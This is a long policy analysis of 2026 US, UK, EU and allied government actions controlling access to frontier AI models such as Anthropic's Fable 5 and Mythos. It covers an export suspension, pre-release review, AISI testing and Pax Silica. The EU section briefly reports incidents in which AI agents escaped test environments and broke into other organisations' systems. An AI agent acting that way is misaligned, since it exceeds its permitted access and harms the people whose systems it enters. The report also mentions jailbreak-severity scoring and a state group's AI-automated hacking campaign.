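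The suspicion of favouritism came from a separate dispute, in which Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had designated it a supply-chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. In August a federal judge ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism, as NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* reported.

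That ruling does not show why Commerce acted. The administration also asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 in June, which suggests that officials were worried about more than one company's models. But it made that request before the launch, whereas it gave Anthropic an order with a 90-minute deadline. According to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*, Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, called the move "simply cartoonish" and could not tell whether the motive was hostility to Anthropic or extreme caution about security.

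The government's best answer is that it had to act quickly and had no better law. Officials who believe that a public model could help a hostile state break into American computers cannot wait months for a new regulation, or longer for Congress. An is-informed letter could bind Anthropic the same evening. If Sacks is right, the company had already declined to act voluntarily. The export lawyer Loveless argues in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. Commerce also lifted the ban once it was satisfied with the safeguards. Kessler told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

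This is a good argument for having an emergency power, but a weaker one for this order. If Anthropic's tests are right, several other models could do what had alarmed the government, and foreigners could still use them. The government may have had evidence that Fable 5 was more dangerous than those models, but it did not publish any, even after the emergency had passed.

### What users and defenders lost

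Anthropic says it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. For most of them the ban was an inconvenience, because they could switch to Opus 4.8 or a competitor's model. It was more serious for businesses that had built products on Fable 5. Legion LegalTech said in its complaint that the model was "integral" to its platform, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

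Security teams use the same abilities as attackers, because they have to find a flaw before they can repair it. The open letter of 14 June argued that the ban weakened American defenders and did little to constrain their adversaries (keepingpacenews, *Lessons Being Learned with Fable*). The signatories also said that other models had similar capabilities. These two claims are in tension, because a defender who can find the same flaws with GPT-5.5 has not lost much.

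The complaint is more convincing for Mythos 5, whose hacking abilities Anthropic describes as unique. Selected American organisations lost two weeks in which they could have used it to find and repair flaws. Foreign partners lost more time, because the 26 June exemption excluded them. When Commerce lifted the ban, Anthropic was still negotiating with the government about restoring their access. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), those affected included allied cyber defenders and safety institutes, as well as the EU, which Anthropic had offered access only days before the ban.

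The order may also have made the safeguards harder to repair. Rozenshtein warned that restricting releases to foreign nationals could keep some of the researchers needed for the repairs away from the model. Commerce exempted Anthropic's foreign staff after two weeks, but only for Mythos 5.

Against these losses, the government gained Anthropic's promises of closer cooperation and a classifier that blocks one technique. The ban could not have kept such capabilities from rivals for long. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) cites an estimate by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert that open models trail the frontier by six to nine months. A delay of that length can be valuable if defenders use it to repair their software, but the shutdown took the best tool for those repairs away from defenders too.

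### What power Commerce kept

Lutnick withdrew the controls on the two models but still claimed the power to impose them. Kessler told Congress in July that BIS could use the "tools at our disposal" to restrict the spread of a model if its developer did not follow the executive order of 2 June, which set up a voluntary government review before release. He said developers were now aware of this. HSF Kramer concludes that staying out of the review now carries a significant risk.

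This threat remains even though the legal theory is weak, because a developer that sues may win after several months but can lose customers and revenue in the meantime. Anthropic, which had confidentially filed to go public, chose to negotiate. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) calls the outcome a "fragile truce".

A future ban could also be easier to carry out. During the shutdown, Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect users' citizenship and nationality, presumably so it could comply with such an order. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need nationality checks too. If developers can tell which users are American, Commerce can block foreigners without blocking American voters and businesses.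 Such an order would meet less resistance at home, so the government might be more willing to issue it.

### Less drastic tools

Commerce could have written a narrower order that same evening, restricting only Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, or only users in the countries that section 744.22 covers. It could also have exempted Anthropic's own staff from the start. Alternatively, Fable 5 could have stayed online but sent almost all security-related requests to Opus 4.8 until Anthropic had improved the classifiers. Fable 5 already rerouted blocked requests this way, though it is unclear how quickly Anthropic could have widened the filter.

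For future cases, Mayer Brown suggests that BIS publish a control under 0Y521, a holding category in the export rules. The control could set technical thresholds for every developer, which would be fairer than a private letter to one company. BIS would first have to decide which capabilities are dangerous enough to control.

Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. A jailbreak would score higher if it gave an attacker much more than existing tools do, worked for many kinds of attack, took little effort to turn into a real attack and was easy to obtain. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score low on the first two criteria. Its score on the other two is less clear. A government could set a different response for each level of severity, but it would need its own testers, because developers have an interest in low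 scores.

Martijn Rasser makes the most developed proposal in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026). He calls for a statutory agency that would review the security of frontier models and have emergency powers proportionate to the problem it finds. The agency would apply the same process to every developer whose models raise comparable concerns. Rasser expects critics to say that industry or politicians would capture the agency. He answers that the existing system is already open to capture, since in June the government acted on one company's unvalidated claims about another company's product. He therefore wants the agency's design to include safeguards against capture and adequate funding.

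The decision would still be hard under the proposal, because the new agency's officials would sometimes have to act at short notice with incomplete evidence, and a president could pressure them. But they would have testers, a published standard and milder options than a complete shutdown. Congress would have to create the agency, and until it does, Commerce can use the same kind of letter again.

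Rasser also wants a path towards mutual recognition, under which allied governments would accept one another's reviews. Britain's AI Security Institute had tested Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but the is-informed procedure did not require Commerce to consider the institute's findings.

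## Testing before release: Washington's first look and Britain's access

Ten days before the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5, President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which invites developers to let the US government examine their most capable unreleased models for up to 30 days before other outside partners receive them. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tests unreleased models by agreement with developers. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. The White House reportedly dropped the request in October.

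### What the order asks for

The order is about a model's ability to attack computer systems. It directs several agencies to maintain a classified benchmark of cyber skills. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence service, then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A model that was excellent at biology but poor at hacking would apparently fall outside the order.

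A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, then work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" that get the model next. The 30 days end when those partners receive the model, and the order doesn't limit how long they can have it before the public does, so the public could wait longer than 30 days. TechTarget reported that a draft in May gave the government 90 days.

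The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that, before the order, Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to let the Commerce Department's standards institute see major models before and after release. The order added the NSA, a secret threshold and a government role in choosing the first users. The paper also lists ways the review could fail: a developer can decline to take part, the criteria may be too narrow, or 30 days may be too short. Collecting sensitive details of unreleased models on federal systems also gives spies another target.

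### The unpublished framework

The agencies had until 1 August to design the framework for carrying out these provisions. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported on 3 August that it was final and that the White House would discuss it with companies the next day. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. By September a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups was asking for the framework to be published. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, adds that open-source developers had largely been left out of the preview. The framework was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covers.

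There is a good case for keeping the tests themselves secret, because published tasks would show developers what to train for and hostile states which skills worry Washington most. But this doesn't explain why the deadlines and the developer's rights have to be secret too. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that export controls have long combined public thresholds with classified assessments. A chip maker can work out a chip's total processing performance (TPP) from its data sheet and know whether exporting it requires a licence.

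A public limit on training compute would be just as easy to check but a poor guide to danger, because further training can change a model's capabilities while using little extra compute. De Mooy therefore wants the government to publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review. She also wants written reasons for any restriction, an appeal to another authority, and a maximum review period, after which the developer may release the model. At present a developer could not sue merely because a review had overrun, since the order creates no rights enforceable against the government.

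*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, asks whether a cyber review needs 30 days or whether that was simply what could be negotiated. If the period was cut from 90 days, as reported, negotiation seems the more likely explanation.

### The staged release of GPT-5.6

The government acted before the framework was ready. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, two weeks after the order against Anthropic. Instead it began with a small group of partners and said the government had requested this. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, introduced the change with the words "Bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

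OpenAI complied, describing this as the best way to reach wider access, but said it did not believe this kind of process "should become the long-term default" (RANE, 2026).

It is unclear who chose the first users. OpenAI said only that it had told the government about the partners' participation, whereas RANE says that the government vetted them. De Mooy says that roughly 100 organisations have been approved and that nobody has published the selection criteria. A place on the list is valuable because a company with early access can repair its software or build products before its competitors see the model. The Center for American Progress also worries that an administration could secretly favour one party by admitting its national committee before an election and leaving out the other's. This case is hypothetical, but outsiders might never learn of such favouritism under the present arrangement.

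### Whether this is a licence

The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security argues that the president could not have created such a requirement without authority from a statute, and that the courts would have stopped him if he had tried.

The Center for American Progress accepts that no single step created a licence but argues that the steps together amount to one. Commerce had just forced Anthropic's models off the market, so OpenAI had reason to treat a request as an instruction, and it waited for approval before the full launch. The complaint also comes from outside the president's opposition. On the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the order a "de facto involuntary" system of preapproval. In July,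 Kessler warned Congress that BIS had tools to use against developers who ignored the order. That warning added a penalty that a voluntary scheme would lack.

The critics are largely right about OpenAI and Anthropic, because the Commerce Department can simply write to them and they have much to lose from a quarrel with the government, but they would be wrong about a foreign developer that published its weights without asking anyone. Even the American companies are not legally obliged to give in to the pressure.

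An informal licence is worse for developers than a formal one in one respect, because a company that has agreed to a request has no refusal to appeal. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser quoted by PYMNTS, called the system "almost vibes-based" and blamed the administration for dismissing the risks and so failing to hire the experts it needed. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* is more hopeful, arguing that the order at least starts to build a way to measure when a model has become dangerous, which any binding system would need.

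### What Britain did with early access

AISI, which Britain set up in 2023, cannot demand access to a model and relies on agreements with developers. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, has a legal power to evaluate models. By October 2025 AISI had tested more than 30 models, some before release and some after, according to a parliamentary answer by Narayan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*. The government usually does not say which ones. When an MP asked about the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the government gives no "running commentary".

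In April 2026, AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview and found a marked jump in the model's ability to attack computer systems. About a week after Anthropic announced the model, the UK government's *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026) reported the finding and warned that such models could find weaknesses in software and write the code to exploit them. Because of the testing, ministers did not have to rely on Anthropic's own account, which might have overstated or understated what the model could do.

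In June a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been one of a handful of organisations with access to both Mythos and Fable before release, as Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records. AISI also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

### The reported request to withhold models

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI. According to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release testing. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the gap in a letter to Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee. Anthropic said the model was available only to a set of American organisations. It also said it was coordinating with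 the US government to widen access at home and abroad, according to the Greek news site Enikos.

Politico offered an explanation on 24 September, reporting that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. Its sources were a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. A British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. No government confirmed the request on the record. Britain said publicly only that AISI was still working closely with the Americans and the companies.

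According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, the American official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". That claim is hard to reconcile with AISI's early access to Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra. American reviewers may have finished with those models first, or the policy may have been newer than the official suggested. Anthropic has not said that it withheld Mythos 5.1 because of the request, although the timing makes this likely.

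### The reversal in October

The claim that the White House changed its mind comes from the Telegraph, which reported on 11 October that American developers could again share unreleased models with AISI. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about it, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, writes that the Telegraph also reported that the restored access covered Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and followed lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister.

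Narayan confirmed part of this in a speech in London the next day. He said AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. But the September request had reportedly gone to OpenAI and Anthropic, so testing a Google model does not show that either had resumed sharing. In press accounts of the speech, he named no model from either company.

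He also said that Britain had worked with the US government to "retain" access, according to a Bloomberg story that NDTV Profit carried as *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Ministers had never admitted to losing access beyond the one Anthropic model, but his other remarks suggest that more had been in doubt. He said a recent summit with King Charles III had helped bring ministers and executives together, and he was confident, "as a consequence of the conversations we've had", that AISI would be able to test the latest models.

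It is therefore on the record that AISI missed Mythos 5.1 and was testing other new models by mid-October. Unnamed officials from both countries said the White House made a request. The claim that it withdrew the request comes mainly from the Telegraph, although Narayan's remarks fit that account well.

### Testing a model and using it

RUSI divides access to frontier models into three kinds. Governments want to see and assess a model, and the American order gives Washington access first. Independent evaluators test its safety and security so that others can rely on it. Defenders, such as the companies in Anthropic's Project Glasswing, use it to find and repair flaws in their own systems. AISI is a government body but works much like an independent evaluator.

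A government that tests a model can learn how well the model hacks, how easily users can get round its safeguards and roughly what the government's own defenders should prepare for. What the government learns depends on how much access the developer gives it. There is no agreed standard for how much access is enough, and RUSI expects evaluators to need more as models become more sophisticated.

Tests before release also have limits. Many use harmless substitutes for real attacks, and the results depend heavily on "scaffolding", the software around a model that gives it tools and lets it work through a task in steps. Anthropic has described how a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercially available model and its own scaffolding to automate most of an operation against about 30 targets in late 2025. A tester with cruder scaffolding could have underestimated the same model.

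Testing does not give a government the right to use the model afterwards. If AISI had tested Mythos 5.1 for a fortnight and found that the model could break into hospital software, AISI could have warned the hospitals and perhaps told them which flaws it had found. But the hospitals could not have used the model to search the rest of their systems, because Anthropic offered it only to American organisations. Narayan said in October that two British government pilots had used frontier AI to identify more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities. Defenders need continuing access to do such work, and AISI's return to testing does not provide it.

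The United States is pursuing both. Three days after the June order, Trump signed a memorandum telling national-security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service. Britain has no comparable leverage over American developers, and AISI cannot stop a release, whatever its tests find.

### One tester or two

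Washington says it goes first so that it can secure American systems before its partners see a model. This makes some sense, because anyone with early access to a very good hacking model gets a head start in finding flaws, and each additional user increases the risk that the model, or knowledge of those flaws, could leak. AISI's government also has an intelligence service, so even a friendly American official might prefer to repair the most important systems before AISI gets access.

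Still, this is a reason to give Washington a head start, not to keep Britain out until release. Testers can work over a network without receiving the weights, and the two countries already share far more sensitive secrets through the Five Eyes. They also run much of the same software. If American agencies find a flaw and repair only their own systems, British hospitals and banks remain exposed, as do American companies with offices in London.

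A second tester may catch flaws that the first one misses. If, hypothetically, American testers caught 70 per cent of a model's serious flaws and British testers, working independently, caught 50 per cent, together they would miss 15 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for the Americans alone. The real gain would be smaller because the two teams would try many of the same attacks. The order allows up to 30 days, which should leave time for AISI to join after an initial American review.

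The weak state of the US government's civilian testing centre strengthens the case. The Commerce Department's centre, formerly CAISI, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, published in November. It has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to an office of the White House. The NSA almost certainly has more hacking expertise than either body, but its assessments are classified, so they would give outsiders little help in checking whether the White House had treated two developers alike.

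AISI is not fully independent either, because it relies on developers' goodwill to get models and could lose access to the next one if it publishes a harsh evaluation. But a British evaluation still gives Congress, allied governments and customers a second opinion from officials who do not answer to the American president. That would have been useful in June, when Commerce and Anthropic disagreed about the strength of Fable 5's safeguards.

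Narayan has been frank about how secure the arrangement is, saying that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Conner also asks whether the unpublished framework bars developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, AISI's access is an exception that the White House can withdraw. If it does not, the September episode suggests that a request to the developers might be enough to end that access.

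## Europe, the G7 and Pax Silica: bargaining for access

When Anthropic introduced Mythos in April 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute was reportedly the only organisation outside the United States with access to it. The European Union's cybersecurity agency began testing a version five months later, when Anthropic had already released a newer one. Allies also raised the issue of access at the G7 and in the run-up to a NATO summit. Many of them joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure the supply chains behind AI. Ten of its members have agreed to protect the technology together, but they have not promised to share models.

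### The EU's request for Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April as part of Project Glasswing, its programme for cyber defenders. The Next Web's *Anthropic's Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* lists eleven founding partners, including Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and forty more organisations that run critical infrastructure. Britain's institute was the only foreign organisation included, according to Info.sk's *Anthropic ponúkol EÚ prístup k svojmu obávanému AI modelu Mythos* (2026).

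European officials worried most about banks. According to Tech Brew's *AI access becomes diplomatic currency*, Germany's central bank warned in April that European governments needed to ask for access to Mythos to protect their financial institutions. Several American banks were already arranging access and could repair flaws that their European competitors did not know about. In May Anthropic stayed away from a European Parliament hearing on the model's risks, which one Dutch member called "extremely worrying".

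In late April an official told the Wall Street Journal that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand Glasswing from about 50 organisations to 120. The White House feared misuse and thought Anthropic had too little computing power to add users without slowing the service for federal agencies.

In April, OpenAI released a cyber model to thousands of vetted defenders. In May, it saw an opportunity in Europe and offered partners there the next version, GPT-5.5-Cyber. The European Commission, the EU's executive, said its talks with Anthropic were "not yet at the same stage".

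Anthropic told Brussels that it needed Washington's permission, and American officials generally opposed sharing Mythos with foreign governments because they wanted to keep the American lead, according to a CNBC report relayed in Investor.bg's *Anthropic дава на ЕС достъп до АІ модела си Mythos*. Commerce did not yet require a licence for foreign use of Anthropic's models in May, so it is unclear what legal permission the company could have needed, and it probably meant political consent.

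At a meeting in San Francisco at the end of May, Anthropic nevertheless offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The Commission confirmed the talks on 1 June, according to CNA's *EU has had productive meetings with Anthropic over possible future access*. The two sides had not settled the terms, including what access to EU systems Anthropic would get in return. That access was a sensitive issue because inspecting the EU's networks would show Anthropic where they are weak.

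Eleven days later, the Commerce Department barred foreigners from Mythos 5, the new version, while ENISA still had no access. When Commerce withdrew the order on 30 June, the Commission said it hoped to intensify its talks with Anthropic and was using GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime. On 10 September, the Commission announced that ENISA had received Mythos 5 and was testing it. ENISA would not get Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released nine days earlier, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026).

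ENISA received OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra about a week after its launch, according to TecnoAndroid's *Mythos 5 di Anthropic sotto esame ENISA*. It waited three months for Mythos 5, or five counting from Mythos Preview. Both companies answer to the US government, so American policy cannot explain the whole difference. Anthropic had chosen to limit its best hacking model to a short list of users, so each new user had to negotiate access.

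Anthropic said in June that Glasswing reached "more than 15 countries", with users in health care, communications, power and water. Reuters took this to mean access Anthropic had already given, while Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* describes a plan to add 150 organisations. The June order cut off any foreign organisation that had Mythos 5. After the order was withdrawn, Anthropic and the administration continued the expansion, though Commerce kept the power to stop it. Mythos 5.1 then went only to American organisations, so the remaining foreign users were a version behind.

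### What the AI Act lets Brussels demand

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, gives the Commission two powers over companies that develop general-purpose models. Article 91 lets it demand documents and any other information it needs to check a developer's compliance. Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model itself if that information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, roughly a danger of large-scale harm in the EU. The law presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Diffusion Rule's threshold for controlled weights.

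To evaluate a model, the Commission can require access to it over a network or by other technical means, including access to source code, and can appoint independent experts. It has been able to enforce these powers since 2 August 2026. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

ENISA's tests of Mythos 5 were probably not a use of this power, though TecnoAndroid presents them as one of the first. The power belongs to the Commission, not to ENISA, and the Commission attributed the access to "constructive engagement with Anthropic". The threat of a formal demand may have helped, since the two sides settled within six weeks of the power taking effect. But OpenAI had offered its cyber model in May without such a threat, so competition between the developers may have helped the EU as much as the law did.

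Article 92 lets officials examine a model only to judge its risks and the developer's compliance. Like Britain's testing agreements, it does not give them a right to use the model for their own defence. If they find a serious risk, the Commission can tell the developer to reduce it and, as a last resort, can restrict or withdraw the model in the EU. That gives the Commission strong power over developers that want European customers, but it does not help governments get more access.

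The power also applies mainly once a model is on the market, because the Act largely exempts earlier research and testing. It therefore does not give Brussels the pre-release access that Washington and London have negotiated. Anthropic could also argue that Mythos 5.1 is not on the European market, because it offers the model only to American organisations. The Commission has a stronger case for using the power on Mythos 5, since Anthropic sells the same underlying model worldwide under the name Fable 5.

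European and American law could also conflict. If Article 92 had been enforceable in June, the Commission could have demanded access to Mythos 5 while the US Commerce Department forbade its release to foreigners. Anthropic would then have faced a European fine for refusing and American criminal penalties for complying, and it would almost certainly have obeyed the American order.

In October the Commission asked Anthropic and OpenAI for information about incidents in which their AI agents escaped test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. People quoted in Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* said it may open formal proceedings in December or January, and that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks, despite the exemption for research. A formal case would be awkward for the Commission, which is also asking both companies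 for access to their newest models.

### The "trusted partners" plan at Evian

The G7 leaders met at Evian in France three days after the June order. Three diplomatic sources told Reuters that several delegations discussed giving "trusted partners" access to advanced American models, mainly in talks with Commerce Secretary Lutnick around the opening dinner on 15 June (*G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*, The Jerusalem Post). The sources did not say which government had proposed the idea. Two days later, the G7 put a "trusted partnership" to the heads of AI companies (Rose, 2026, *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs*).

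The plan might have given foreign partners access despite the ban on foreign users, mainly so that G7 countries could strengthen their cyber defences. One source said the partners could be countries or companies. If France were the partner, its government could presumably decide which French agencies and hospitals needed the model most, but it might have no say in who was left out if the partners were companies, because Washington or the developer would pick them.

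Reuters described the talks as ongoing, and they do not appear to have produced a general right of access. The "trusted partners" that Lutnick exempted later in June were American organisations, and ENISA got Mythos 5 through its own negotiations with Anthropic.

### NATO and Australia

European allies were still asking for access as NATO's leaders prepared to meet in Ankara on 7 and 8 July. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) cited a Politico report that the issue would be a background concern at the meeting but hardly feature in its official business. American agencies were already testing Mythos for cyber defence and digital espionage. In one government test, the model had found vulnerabilities in classified American systems within hours.

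Helen Popp, Estonia's cyber ambassador, argued that allies could use every capability available to their adversaries if they moved first. But an ally that needs American permission cannot decide to do so on its own. The NATO treaty commits members to defend one another but does not oblige them to share software.

Australia was also excluded, although it has closer intelligence ties with Washington than most NATO members do. According to HeadTopics, Australia's security agencies could not use Mythos at first, and neither could Australians working on AI in the United States. HeadTopics also reports that the administration partly relaxed the ban after a couple of months. The June order lasted 18 days, so HeadTopics may have treated the order and Anthropic's earlier restrictions as a single ban.

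Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, called the exclusion a mistake because the United States relies on its Five Eyes partners. She wants them to share a "Western stack" of software. David Wroe of Good Ancestors said that Australia obviously wanted to be first in line, but that he understood why American companies and officials were careful with such powerful tools.

Britain belongs to the same intelligence partnership as Australia and had access to Mythos from the start. This is most likely because Britain also had an experienced testing institute with existing agreements, so Anthropic gained something in return. Australia only recently announced its own AI safety institute.

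### Which allied governments use the models

The United States is the best-documented user of Mythos for intelligence work. The NSA has had access since April, and the White House opposed expanding the Glasswing list partly to protect service for the NSA and other federal agencies.

The publicly known allied arrangements are for testing and cyber defence. Britain's institute evaluates new models, and two British government pilots have used frontier AI to look for vulnerabilities. ENISA is testing Mythos 5 and has access to OpenAI's cyber model, which OpenAI reserves for vetted defenders. Public accounts do not mention military planning or intelligence collection, and the detailed terms are mostly unpublished.

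The Emirates' defence ministry can import advanced American chips without a licence, but this does not show which models the ministry runs. Intelligence services rarely announce their tools, so the lack of public examples is only weak evidence that allies do not use frontier models in this way.

### Pax Silica

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 with Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea as founding partners. The United Arab Emirates and Qatar joined in January, as Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) reports. India followed in February, and the EU, Germany, the Netherlands and Greece joined in June. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists 21 members at that point, counting the EU as one.

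Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state who leads the group, explained its purpose in remarks published by the Hudson Institute. He said the United States has to produce the best technology, make "American-led systems" the global default and secure its supply chains. He also complained that opponents were using dependency "as a leash", obviously referring to China. China processes about 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, the metals used in strong magnets, and makes 94 per cent of permanent magnets, according to Hindustan Times' *San Francisco Declaration*.

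An ally that lost access to Mythos in June could say much the same about Washington. The EU joined Pax Silica the same week that Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for American organisations but not for foreign ones.

### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026 the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity with nine other members: Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Helberg expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the following week, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Anews. But on 25 November the Chinese official newspaper Science and Technology Daily, in *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), still described the signatories as the United States and nine others,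 and called the group an "exclusive small circle".

Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces the full text, most of which defines what the signatories want to protect. "Sensitive technologies" include goods, software, materials and knowledge that could give hostile actors a military advantage or undue economic leverage. "Critical infrastructure" includes the ports, energy systems, networks and digital platforms on which AI supply chains depend. The signatories affirm that protecting both is "a shared endeavor" and that it is important to cooperate in enforcing their existing policies.

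They also resolve to set up working groups. The State Department proposes five, on innovation policy, the use of AI in key sectors, supply chains, "safe harbors" and security hubs, and the security and resilience of AI.

The declaration's preamble recognises the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies", but no signatory commits to supplying models or anything else. The declaration sets no quantities or deadlines, and it gives a partner that loses access no way to complain. The weights of an advanced model would probably count as a sensitive technology, so the declaration is more about keeping models from rivals than giving them to allies.

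The working groups may still produce something useful. According to Hindustan Times, the real test is whether partners get better access to chips, minerals and energy infrastructure. BIS announced its rule on rented computing power on the day of the signing, which was a poor sign. Within hours of signing a declaration on shared protection, Singapore faced a new American licence requirement for advanced chips. Israel also signed, but the new rule keeps chip designers based there from qualifying as "authorized".

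BIS could reply that it is doing what the declaration asks, since the signatories want to stop illicit transfers such as diversion through partner countries. But American agencies wrote the rule themselves, and the other signatories can only comment on it like everyone else.

### What each side gives and gets

| Party | Gives | Gets |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Chips, some access to models, places in the working groups | Help with export enforcement, suppliers outside China, customers for American AI |
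| European Union | Membership of Pax Silica and a large market for American developers | OpenAI's cyber model and GPT-6 Astra, Mythos 5 after three months, no Mythos 5.1 as of September |
| Britain | Testing expertise, a signature on the declaration | Early testing of most models, with an interruption in September |
| Australia | Intelligence cooperation, a signature, possibly a training site | No priority for Mythos that either government has announced |
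| United Arab Emirates | Investment in the United States, fewer AI ties with China, a signature | Chips for approved buyers and the Abu Dhabi campus |
| Singapore | A signature and a say in how to prevent diversion | Places in the working groups, plus a new licence requirement for chips |

Partners' contributions tend to last longer than what they receive in return. An Emirati investment in a Texan data centre stays in Texas, and a testing method that Britain has shared remains known. Access to a model can be withdrawn the same day, while chips fall somewhere in between.

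The partners make things that the United States needs. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korean companies make much of the memory that AI chips use. But withholding these supplies would hurt the partners' own companies, and it would take effect too slowly to be much use in a dispute over a model that will be out of date in six months.

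### Washington's case for choosing

The risk of leaks is one reason to keep the list of users short. The Next Web reports that members of a private online forum gained access to Mythos without permission on the day Anthropic announced it. American officials may also not know how well a foreign ministry protects its accounts. Computing power was limited in April, and if Anthropic could not serve everyone, somebody had to decide who would get access first.

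Selective access is also useful in bargaining. The Emirates, for example, have offered a great deal in exchange for chips. President Trump told Axios that "we are leading everybody by a lot" and that Europe was losing its way entrepreneurially. He also criticised Britain for leaving North Sea energy untapped. Axios concludes that this White House sees an ally as a country that helps the United States win the AI race. A government that wants such help would lose leverage if it promised models to every ally in advance.

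These reasons point to different partners, however. If the concern is security, Australia should be among the first to get access because it already protects many American secrets, whereas a state with money or minerals to offer is better placed if the aim is to bargain. Washington has not said how it weighs the two, so a government it turns down cannot tell whether to improve its security or invest more.

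### The partners' case for agreed rules

Few countries have done better from bilateral deals than the United Arab Emirates, but Omran Sharaf, its assistant foreign minister for advanced science and technology, wants trusted partners to help design the controls. He told Axios that countries could then apply similar standards, "rather than having something that gets imposed".

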